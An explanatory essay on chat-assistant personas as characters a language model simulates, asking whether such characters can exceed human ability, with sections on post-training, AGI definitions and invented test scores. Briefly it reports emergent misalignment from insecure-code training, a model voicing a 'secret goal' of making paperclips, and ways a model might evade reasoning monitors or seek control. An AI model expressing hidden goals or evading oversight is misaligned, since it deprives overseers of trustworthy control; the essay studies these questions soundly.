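# Chat assistant personas as characters with no human counterpart

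## How a text predictor comes to speak as an assistant

A chat assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. People use these assistants for legal questions, chemistry problems, translation and verse, sometimes in the same conversation. The replies come from a large language model, a neural network that predicts which piece of text comes next. The helpful, well-informed speaker in the chat window is a character whose lines the model produces. The distinction between model and character matters for any claim about how capable the character can be.

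### Predicting text and predicting people

Given the opening "She poured some milk into her", a predictor returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). "Coffee" might get 0.5, "tea" 0.05 and "violin" almost nothing. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote and computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the author wrote "coffee" and about 3 if the author wrote "tea". The algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make such penalties smaller, and repeats this over a very large body of mostly human text. Developers call this stage of training pretraining and the result a base model. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the predictor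 again.

Predicting text well takes more than spelling and grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, gives the example of a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?", which a predictor can continue reliably only if it has learned how to multiply long numbers. Much of the world's text is by or about people, and predicting it well requires learning how people behave. The paper includes a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. David writes a lukewarm reference. To treat that ending as likely, a predictor needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

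The same holds for an online forum. Suppose an angry tenant starts a thread, a second user replies by citing the housing statute, and the tenant posts again. The likely words of the third post depend on the tenant's temper and spelling, and on whether the tenant understood the citation. A predictor that tracked only the topic would do worse than one that also tracked who was speaking. No one has to program this tracking in, because training already penalises worse predictions.

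### The author and the character

Marks and colleagues compare the predictor to an author and the speakers in its output to the author's characters. Asking what David believes or what Hamlet wants makes sense, and it helps a reader predict the next scene. Whether the language model itself has beliefs or wants is a separate and much harder question. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) made the same comparison three years earlier, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in the news. On its account, a language model in a chat is in effect predicting both sides of the conversation, and the software stops it from writing the human's side.

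The comparison with a novelist also separates two reasons a character might get something wrong. If a scientist in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted a foolish scientist or may not know the boiling point. A character can therefore be less able than its author but can hardly be more able, and the predictor's abilities likewise limit those of every character it produces.

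Marks and colleagues do not present the idea as new. They give it a name, the persona selection model ("persona" is their word for a character), and reduce it to two claims:

- During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many different characters, based on those that appear in its training text: real people, fictional people, and AI systems both real and invented.
- Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model's replies, refines the model's picture of one such character, the Assistant, and users of a chat system are mainly interacting with that character.

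Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that the refinements stay roughly within the space of characters the model already had, so that after post-training the Assistant is still a human-like role, but a more tailored one. This raises a question about ability, because most characters in the training text are humans who are each competent in a few things, and it is not obvious which of them the Assistant could be a tailored version of.

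### Fourteen invented conversations

A base model may continue a question with more questions, because many documents that contain one question are lists of questions. A user is more likely to get a helpful answer by presenting the request as part of a document in which such an answer would normally come next.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a prompt, text that the model reads before the user's message, to make a text predictor speak as an assistant. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of fourteen fictional conversations between a human and a helpful AI. The user's request began a fifteenth, and the model wrote the AI's turn. The team wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and meant the prompt as a simple baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Two of them wrote it ad hoc, before the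 team had built any tests.

None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. The paper attributes this to the "personality" the prompt conveyed. The predictor had extended the character from examples of its behaviour to situations the examples did not cover. The prompt tended to lower small models' scores on language and coding tests, but larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well with it as without.

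Askell and colleagues then removed the need for the prompt. They trained a new model so that the probabilities it gave to text without the prompt matched those the old model gave after reading it. The training penalized the difference between the two probability distributions, using a standard measure of distance. They called this context distillation. The character was now encoded in the model's parameters, so it no longer had to be introduced at the start of every chat.

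*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reproduces the opening description from a later version of the prompt, in which the AI tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but ...". When the researchers gave this prompt, which included a couple of coding examples, to a base model for programming, its scores on a set of programming problems rose more than they did after training on human ratings. Describing the next speaker was enough to bring out skill the model already had.

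Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting would achieve much. They worried, among other things, that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training text, so the model would never exceed the performance found there. This was an early form of the argument for a human limit.

### A character with a job and no biography

The two researchers at Anthropic wrote those conversations a year before ChatGPT was released. A satirist imitating a politician can listen to the politician, but the researchers had no working assistant to describe, so they wrote down how one ought to talk. The base model then had to interpret the conversations using science fiction, older chatbots and whatever else was in its training text.

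The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that these conversations left the Assistant character badly underdefined. A base model gets good at inferring who wrote a passage because nearly every passage comes from a person with a past and reasons for writing. The Assistant's lines had no such person behind them, because their human writers were making up dialogue for an imaginary machine. The conversations established the Assistant's manners and purpose, but not what it was or what, if anything, it cared about. When users ask about these things, the model still has to assign probabilities to possible answers. On nostalgebraist's account, it draws partly on what people have written about language models.

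Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, says that the Assistant has a job description but no biography, and cites some evidence about what fills the gap. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet when users asked it about itself, and found active representations of robots, consciousness and entrapment, the stock themes of writing about AI. Yazan also gave four recent models pairs drawn from a list of 32 qualities and asked which quality in each pair a future update should improve. Seven of the eleven highest-ranked qualities concerned clarity, coherence or self-knowledge. Yazan tentatively suggests that this is because the training text often discusses how poorly anyone understands these systems. The result is suggestive at best, since two of the models reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the two options swapped places.

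*Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) replies to nostalgebraist that people are not so different from the Assistant. It points to improvising actors and to speakers who change dialect with their company as evidence that several characters can speak through one body, and it argues that the person someone speaks as when being "themselves" is in some sense a chosen character as well. This is a fair reminder that the Assistant is not alone in lacking a settled self, but the comparison is less convincing for ability. An actor who switches from playing a lawyer to playing a chemist doesn't learn any chemistry by switching, because the same brain with the same education is behind both parts, whereas the predictor behind the Assistant was trained on both professions' textbooks.

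The lack of detail in the original description may matter more here than it does for questions of identity. A novelist who makes a character a country doctor in her fifties has also decided, more or less, how much tax law she knows. The 2021 prompt gave the Assistant no profession or schooling, and the word "knowledgeable" in the later version isn't tied to any subject, so the predictor has nothing in the role to indicate where the Assistant's knowledge should stop.

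### What post-training adds

Developers no longer rely on a prompt alone. In post-training, they run the model on dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust its parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. They may supply good answers for the model to copy, collect ratings of competing answers, or score answers automatically, for instance by running the model's code. Askell and colleagues found that models trained on ranked comparisons were much better at telling better answers from worse ones than models trained to imitate good answers when quality varied by degree, but the two did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong. Ratings and automatic checks reward good answers whether or not any person would have written them, and to that extent they make training less dependent on human examples.

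According to the persona selection model, each training example is also evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues expect training on a reply to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. Their main illustration is a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model trained to slip security holes into code, in answer to ordinary programming requests, went on to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the training requests asked for insecure code outright, the effect went away. The code was much the same in both cases, but asking for it made the reply fit an obliging programmer rather than a malicious one.

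How much ability post-training adds is less settled. Many developers think it mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. On this view, the base model could already write good code but often wrote mediocre code because mediocre code is common, and post-training makes good code the likely output. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining text, which fits the elicitation view. Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models on hard chess puzzles and saw what looked like new skill.

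The model can still behave as a plain text predictor when the usual dialogue format is removed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", without that format, it treated the line as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file instead of answering as the Assistant. The researchers are unsure how complete their account is, and whether it will still hold as post-training grows and systems become more capable.

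### Assistants that learn from assistants

In 2021, the assistant character came before any example of it. That cannot happen again, because people have since posted enormous numbers of conversations with chat assistants, along with reviews, complaints and research papers about them, and developers gather new pretraining text from the same internet. A base model today is trained on a great deal of the Assistant's earlier output. Marks and colleagues suggest that each generation of models may in this way build up a concept of an AI assistant that the next generation can use.

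Fictional AIs also influence how the model behaves. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of an AI's goal in writing about runaway AI. They think it extremely unlikely that post-training had encouraged this goal. An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), which Marks and colleagues also report, provides more direct evidence. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Opinions differ on how large such effects are in practice. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to nostalgebraist that post-training shapes the character so much more strongly that it overrides these effects.

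These experiments concern conduct, but a predictor could learn competence in the same way. A predictor trained on thousands of transcripts in which one non-human speaker moves from contract law to organic chemistry to Portuguese verse has examples of a speaker who does all three.

For each thing the Assistant does, some person may well do it at least as well, but no one person does all of it, in dozens of languages and within seconds. Is the Assistant a counterexample to the claim that the characters a model learns from human text have at most human ability, or does that claim apply only to each ability separately?

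## The argument that simulated characters stay at human level

The argument for a human limit on the Assistant has four premises:

1. People wrote the training text.
2. A simulated character has the abilities of the writers whose text it continues.
3. No writer exceeds human level.
4. The Assistant is such a character.

If all four hold, the Assistant stays at human level. However, premise 2 is about multiple writers, while premise 3 is about each writer individually. A character that continues a lawyer's text in one conversation and a chemist's in the next may have the abilities of both, in which case neither writer's limits would apply to it as a whole. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an online post that rejects the argument, noted that human experts tend to specialise, so a system at expert level in every field would be far more capable than any one person. The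 premises therefore limit, at most, each ability separately. Even that weaker limit would matter, because some people working on AI safety have hoped to rely on it.

### Who makes the argument

People seem to make the argument in conversation more than in print. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* grew out of a conversation at a housewarming party, where another guest suggested that language models could not exceed the people whose text they learn from. In the post's reconstruction of the reasoning, a model could predict text by modelling the people who wrote it, and a model of people needs no fact or skill that people lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it will not appear in the training text, and a model can predict that text equally well without it.

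Published versions of the argument are more guarded. Much of the vocabulary comes from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Scott Alexander summarised it in January 2023 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, saying that a language model plays out texts according to the rules and genres of language, much as physics plays out events according to physical law. He added that a model rewarded for good answers still simulates, but only ever one character, which is close to premise 4.

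Janus allowed that the model itself could exceed human level. In a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, Janus described a universal predictor as "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". On this view, what such a system can learn depends on everything the texts jointly reveal about the world, rather than on the ability of their best writer.

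*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to relying on the human-level limit. It assumes a very powerful model that only predicts, and proposes using it to predict the most useful work that people could produce, such as research on AI safety. The model continues a prompt as its most plausible writer would, so the output will not show a skill that such a writer lacks, even if the model has that skill.

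The researchers illustrate this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote a general essay that began by denying that any single solution exists. When they changed the heading to present the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report introduction that promised a full solution. Each text was the researchers' first attempt, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether the second was the model's best effort or just a document with a bolder claim. Still, whether the model appeared to attempt the problem changed with the supposed author.

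Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what any conceivable person or group of people could do. If a user asks for more than that, the request suggests that no human wrote the document, and the model will predict the work of an AI, possibly a hostile one. So, unlike in the numbered argument, an overly ambitious request may produce the work of a nonhuman writer instead of the best human answer. For the same reason, they advise against the usual chat format, in which the model predicts what an AI says next. They accept something like premise 2 for human characters, but do not treat the Assistant as one of them.

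Simulated characters could also be less capable than the best writers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that even large models will fail to simulate top performers if a prompt cannot single out competent agents, or if those agents act on information the model cannot access. In some of these cases, the expected result is a character of more average ability. The formal results cover small, simplified decision problems, so they give reason to doubt that characters automatically match their best sources, but they don't measure how far today's assistants fall short.

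### Limited power, familiar motives and checkable output

Supporters of the limit hope that it would keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, give them motives that people recognise, and leave their work open to human checking. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) is the clearest statement of all three. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.)

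The essay's argument about power compares two ways of training a program to play chess or Go. A program trained to predict human moves ends up weaker than one trained to win, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, for which the human level has no special significance. Predicting human text should likewise put less pressure on a model to exceed human ability. Learning a fact doesn't help a model predict human text if no person has ever known the fact and it doesn't affect how people think.

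The other two hopes in the essay depend on how developers use the model. If a system solves a hard problem through a long chain of short steps, each written in ordinary English, its way of thinking should look familiar, and people can inspect it. The essay suggests reading samples by hand, having a second model report worrying thoughts, and looking for conclusions that do not follow from the steps before them. A model could escape such checks by forming a plan inside a single step, without writing it down, but according to the essay this would be much harder.

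The essay argues only that simulated characters are likely to stay at human level. It accepts that language models could in theory exceed that level and that systems built from them may surpass people in speed and knowledge. Speed and breadth of knowledge are much of what sets the Assistant apart from a human expert, so even this account allows for an assistant with no human counterpart.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply a similar idea to the risk of human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept everyone's death. A system that seized control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, which training discourages. This is a reasonable point about motives, but history only shows how people behave with human means.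 Nobody knows how a person would behave with far greater power, so the argument about motives depends partly on the system's abilities staying at human level.

Some supporters want human-level characters because they could get more done than any human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* aims for slightly superhuman results, for instance by predicting the outcome of a long research project. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a person at higher speed to produce an "effectively superhuman" safety researcher whom people would have reason to trust. In both plans, the simulated person stays at human level, and the gain comes from how much work that person completes.

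### A harder task than being the writer

None of these hopes requires the predictor to stay at human level. The predictor could be dangerous even if every character were harmless, so claims about it need a separate defence. Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper concerns such dangers. They consider the objection that good prediction requires some internal process that decides what to think about, and that this process might seek control of the outside world to improve its predictions. They reply that the process's choices would never have had a visible effect beyond the computation it runs in, so it would have no reason to model such effects. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it does not depend on how capable the characters are.

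Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. ("GPT" is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

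To make such a list, a person might pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". The predictor sees 8633 first and must then find its factors, which is harder than multiplying. If the list always gives the smaller prime first, that prime must be one of the 24 primes below the square root of 8633. A predictor that cannot factor and spreads its probability evenly over those 24 incurs a penalty of −log(1/24), or about 3.2, while one that can factor incurs almost none. Training therefore rewards a skill that the list's author did not need.

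In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said the post was a response to the argument that AIs trained to imitate human text should not learn abilities that humans lack. He did not expect any GPT model to factor the products of very large primes, and the example shows only that predicting a writer can take more ability than the writing did. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper can also take more ability than writing it, because the researchers could run the experiment and look, while the predictor has to infer what they saw.

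Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, wrote the highest-rated reply to Yudkowsky's piece on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that a GPT is best understood as a predictor and that, in the limit, it would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting it. A model could forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the story and so arrive at that person's conclusion. In the second case, the answer is good because the human reasoning is good. Christiano thought that copying human steps was probably the most useful way to apply these models to most economically relevant tasks, and that AI would transform the economy well before models stopped needing to copy them.

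He also questioned how much a task's difficulty reveals about a system that is far from mastering it. In a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet winning a third of the games takes no skill. Similarly, even if text prediction has no ceiling at human level, a particular model may not have passed that level.

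Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, accepted that the task has no human ceiling but rejected the comparison with being a human. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Kulveit added that predictors have limited resources. Following the same faulty steps is often the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes, and predicting random mistakes is rarely worth the effort. If this is right, a predictor under pressure to save resources may reason more like its human sources than the difficulty of its task would suggest.

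Chess shows how a predictor can exceed human ability, as Yudkowsky argues, while every character it simulates stays at human level. The commenter titotal imagined an advanced model trained on every chess game played between humans, with no games played by computers. To predict all those moves well, the model would need to anticipate both the plans of Magnus Carlsen, the leading player of his generation, and the blunders of beginners, which no player could do. But if asked to continue Carlsen's game, the model would at best produce the move Carlsen would have made. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, would beat the simulated Carlsen as it beats the real one. The model would use its extra ability to tell players apart and anticipate their mistakes.

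The separation is less clear for the list of primes. A user could type in a product that nobody has factored and ask an extremely capable predictor to finish the line. The character is an ordinary list-maker who chose the primes and so knows them, but the user receives a factorisation that no list-maker could have worked out. Tom Shlomi raised a similar problem for chess. If game records name the winner before giving the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level after a heading that announced a win for White. Titotal conceded that this might be enough to beat the best human, but still expected a program trained to win to be much stronger. Premise 2 is therefore least secure for texts that state a result before the process that led to it. The writer already had the result and needed no special skill to record it, but a predictor may need a great deal of skill to complete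 the text.

### Text with many authors or none

Premise 1 is not literally true. Training text can include server logs, instrument readings and games between chess programs, which no person composed. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a predictor that learned to play at Stockfish's level would predict them better. This is true even though a human uploaded the games. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard. The post claims only that human authorship does not rule out learning superhuman chess this way, not that any existing kind of network can do it.

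Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing the training data to a camera's output. The "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into a collection of text, and the predictor learns to model both the procedure and the events. They consider it implausible that a capable model simulates only one author at a time, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings.

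Someone defending the human-level claim could limit premise 1 to text with a recognisable speaker. A table of temperatures has no speaker, and the moves in an engine game do not describe a character who might also give legal advice. This would exclude most of the automatic records, but the predictor may still have learned skills from them. If a model can play like Stockfish when it continues an engine game, post-training might make the same skill available to the Assistant. Whether the Assistant stays at human level would then depend on whether the predictor uses such skills only in the kind of text it learned them from.

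AI-written text is harder to set aside because it often has a speaker, frequently an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues considered removing all such text from the training data so that a model might learn never to predict an AI's words. They noted that if any of it slipped through, "never predict an AI" would no longer fit the data, and that no one knew how to control what a model infers about how its data reached it. They also feared that a sufficiently capable AI could evade the filter by persuading people to write what it wanted.

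The limit might survive without a filter. If the first assistants learned only from people and stayed at human level, their output would be at human level too, and so would the next models to learn from it. This reasoning fails if any generation exceeds its sources in some respect, or if developers reward answers that no person would have written. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the abilities of a model trained only on human text were an "academic" question by 2024, because developers were already using AI-generated data and further training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as systems that learn from rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive base model. Such systems stay close to predicted text but still shift towards whatever scores well, so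 Premise 4 is only partly true of current assistants.

Text written by teams poses a problem for the argument even when every word comes from a person. Dozens of strangers may edit an encyclopedia article over many years. A textbook in its ninth edition contains corrections from uncredited reviewers and teachers. The papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, list thousands of physicists as authors, and no single physicist built the detectors, wrote the software and did all the analysis.

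Distinguishing between writers is useful to a predictor only if it improves predictions. It usually does in a forum argument, where an angry tenant and a calm adviser write differently. Encyclopedia editors, however, work to remove such differences. For a well-edited article, a model of a single imagined speaker who knows all the material may predict the next sentence about as well as a detailed model of forty contributors, while using fewer resources. Articles on medieval law and enzyme chemistry share the same even tone, so the predictor could use the same speaker for both. A base model may therefore already contain a speaker with no human counterpart before post-training.

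Such a speaker might not have all the abilities of the team behind it. A finished article presents what its contributors agreed on and leaves out most of the drafts, failed experiments and arguments that led to it. A predictor could learn to state the team's conclusions without learning to reach new ones or to answer a reader's follow-up question. Text with several authors is stronger evidence that a predictor can simulate a speaker with more than one person's knowledge than that it can simulate one with a team's ability to solve problems.

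Whether premise 3 is true now depends on who counts as the writer. It is true of each contributor, but the finished text can contain more than any one of them knew. If the writer is the whole team, the premise is false by the standard of a single person. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this difficulty by including groups in their limit, and a very broad assistant could fall within that limit. But the wider limit offers less safety. Groups have built nuclear weapons and sequenced the human genome, so a system limited to what groups can do could still be extremely powerful. Its work would also be harder to check. The physicists who found the Higgs boson relied on one another to verify parts of the analysis that most of them could not have verified alone, and a person reading an assistant's answer usually has no such colleagues.

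## What "human level" means when there are many abilities

If a character only plays chess, calling it human-level means that some person plays at least as well. If it has many abilities, the claim could mean that for every ability there is some person who is at least as good, or that some person is at least as good at every ability. A character can satisfy the first meaning but not the second.

Locks and keys show the difference. In most buildings, every lock has a key that opens it, but a single key opens every lock only if the building has a master key.

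To put the claim in symbols, let *c* be the character and *s*(*p*, *a*) the score of person *p* on ability *a*. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some".

- Weak reading: ∀*a* ∃*p*: *s*(*p*, *a*) ≥ *s*(*c*, *a*). For every ability, some person is at least as good as the character, though it may be a different person each time.
- Strong reading: ∃*p* ∀*a*: *s*(*p*, *a*) ≥ *s*(*c*, *a*). One and the same person is at least as good as the character in every ability.

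On the weak reading of "human level", each of the character's abilities is matched by some person. On the strong reading, the character has a human counterpart, one person who matches it in every ability. The strong reading implies the weak one, but the reverse does not follow, because experts tend to specialise and different people may match different abilities.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the researcher Richard Ngo relied on this distinction when he predicted that AI would beat any human at writing practical plans by the end of 2025. He meant any one human across many fields, not the best in each field. His example was writing business plans for all the companies that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. An AI could write better plans on average than any individual, even if every industry had a specialist who wrote better plans for that industry.

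### An example with three people

Suppose a chemist, a lawyer, a historian and the Assistant each take tests in chemistry, law and history. The scores below are invented. The last row shows the three people working as a team, assuming that the best person handles each subject and that coordinating doesn't lower their scores.

| | Chemistry | Law | History | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
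| Chemist | 90 | 30 | 20 | 47 | 20 |
| Lawyer | 25 | 88 | 30 | 48 | 25 |
| Historian | 20 | 35 | 92 | 49 | 20 |
| Assistant | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Team | 90 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 88 |

The Assistant scores below the best person in each subject, so the weak reading holds. The strong reading fails because each person scores below the Assistant in at least one subject: the chemist by 50 points in law, the lawyer by 55 in chemistry, and the historian by 60 in chemistry.

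The value of this breadth depends on the task. A user with three unrelated questions and access to the specialists would do better to ask them. But a lawsuit over a river that a dye works poisoned in the 1920s, for example, requires identifying the compound, tracing who owned the works and establishing who is liable today, and a serious mistake in any part loses the case. If the result is only as good as its weakest part, the chemist alone scores 20, the lawyer 25 and the historian 20, while the Assistant scores 80 and the team scores 88.

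Performance on most real tasks falls between the average of the abilities involved and the weakest of them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) allows for this by calculating a system's overall score with a range of exponents, which control how heavily low scores count. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents pull the result towards the weakest score. With an exponent of −1, the chemist gets 32, the lawyer 35 and the historian 34. The Assistant gets 80 with every exponent because its three scores are equal.

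The lawsuit is also a problem for the weak reading. If handling such a case counts as a single ability, the Assistant scores 80 on it and the best person 25, so the Assistant exceeds human level even on the weak reading. The same problem arises with an exam that covers every subject and sets the pass mark in each at the Assistant's own score. A person can pass it only by matching the Assistant in every subject, so if such exams count as abilities, the weak reading holds only when the strong one does. Anyone who defends the weak reading alone therefore has to not count combined tasks as abilities, or show that the Assistant cannot really combine its skills in different subjects.

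### Teams and time limits

The team's score of 88 assumes perfect cooperation. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on societies of AI agents, defines collective intelligence as a group result better than the best member could achieve alone:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is what member *i* produces alone, *g* is what the group produces, and *I* is the way its members interact. The team in the example easily meets this condition, since 88 is more than 25. But the paper also points out that agents who never read each other's work are just separate agents. If the chemist, the lawyer and the historian each attempted the lawsuit alone, the best result would still be 25. Real teams fall between these two cases, because the chemist may not realise that the date when a dye came into use would help the historian, and the historian may not know to ask. If such failures lower the team's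 score by more than eight points, it does worse than the Assistant.

The two readings also converge if teams are allowed. If some person can match the Assistant in each ability, a team of those people can match it in all of them, provided they cooperate perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues' wider limit includes groups, so it allows for an assistant with no human counterpart.

What people can do also depends on how much time they have. The lawyer could learn enough chemistry to follow the expert evidence with a year to study, but not with an hour. Ngo defines a "*t*-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. He estimates that a one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects or become proficient in a new field. He also defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI,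 which beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

A commenter objected that Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, can answer a hard question in one second because he has spent years building up intuitions about the subject. Ngo thought it unfair to pick questions that one expert had been studying, since a model would know things about the wider subject that the expert did not. Still, giving a person and the Assistant the same time to answer does not make the comparison equal, because both learned most of what they know beforehand and the limit does not count that time.

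Speed could also count as a separate ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring speed separately. They consider it partly a matter of thinking, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. If the list of abilities includes writing a competent page within seconds, no person matches the Assistant at it, and the weak reading fails without any comparison of knowledge.

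### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways to exceed human intelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together, across many general fields, far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

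Each form suits different tasks. A collective does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

The Assistant does not fit fully into any of these categories. It answers very quickly, but a speed superintelligence would do everything a typical person can do, including settling into a new job over several months and remembering what it had learned. The Assistant resembles a collective in having much of the knowledge of several professions, but it is a single speaker with no colleagues to consult. The reading guide notes that companies and governments are slower than the people in them, and that one fast system could in principle use as many different approaches as a group. The Assistant avoids that slowness, but a system that scores 80 where three people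 together score 88 falls short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which would far outperform every existing institution.

There is a weaker case for quality superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a loosely organised collective might be unable to solve problems whose parts all depend on each other and whose steps nobody can check separately, in a passage quoted in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*. If the river lawsuit were such a problem, the team might score well below 88, and a single mind that knew all three subjects would have an advantage. But Bostrom was thinking of problems that might need new kinds of understanding, and a score of 80 in each subject is not evidence of that. The Assistant is closest to a small, fast collective in the form of one speaker.

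### Which people the definitions use

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also compare machines with people, but not always with the same people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles of skilled adults. On most cognitive tasks, a "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" one does better than everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For writing in English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

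Because the comparison group changes with the task, a Competent AGI would have to equal the median chemist in chemistry and the median translator in translation. Probably no person does this across most tasks, so even a system at this modestly named level could lack a human counterpart. A system at the levels from Competent to Exceptional could violate only the strong reading, while a Superhuman system violates the weak one too.

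Morris and colleagues divided systems by breadth into two groups, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A graded scale suits the Assistant better, since the question is how many more fields it covers than the few one person can.

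*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It expressly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such adults know as the standard. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this type of definition highly for specifying its comparison group precisely.

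An assistant can fall well short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it and still have no human counterpart. Their definition requires the machine to be at least as good as a person in every ability, while the strong reading requires a person who is at least as good as the machine in every ability. Neither requirement is met if a system has no lasting memory, and so is worse than a well-educated adult in that respect, but is better than any such adult across law, chemistry and Portuguese combined. GPT-5's low total is therefore not good evidence for the human-level claim.

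Burnell and colleagues propose a study that would provide better evidence on the strong reading than most studies do. It would give the same tests to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would show what share of the sample the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory and attention. Each person would also have a score for each faculty, so researchers could look for one person who equalled or exceeded the system in all ten.

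The percentiles alone would not be enough to show how many people match a system in every faculty. If a system scores exactly at the median in all ten, half the sample does at least as well throughout when the same people do best at everything, but only about one person in a thousand does when the faculties are unrelated (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

Other definitions compare AI with many experts combined. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks. It acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence and compares it to that of a large group of top experts combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence, a further step, as exceeding the abilities of large organisations of people. The Assistant in the example meets neither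 standard, since it scores 80 in subjects where the experts score around 90.

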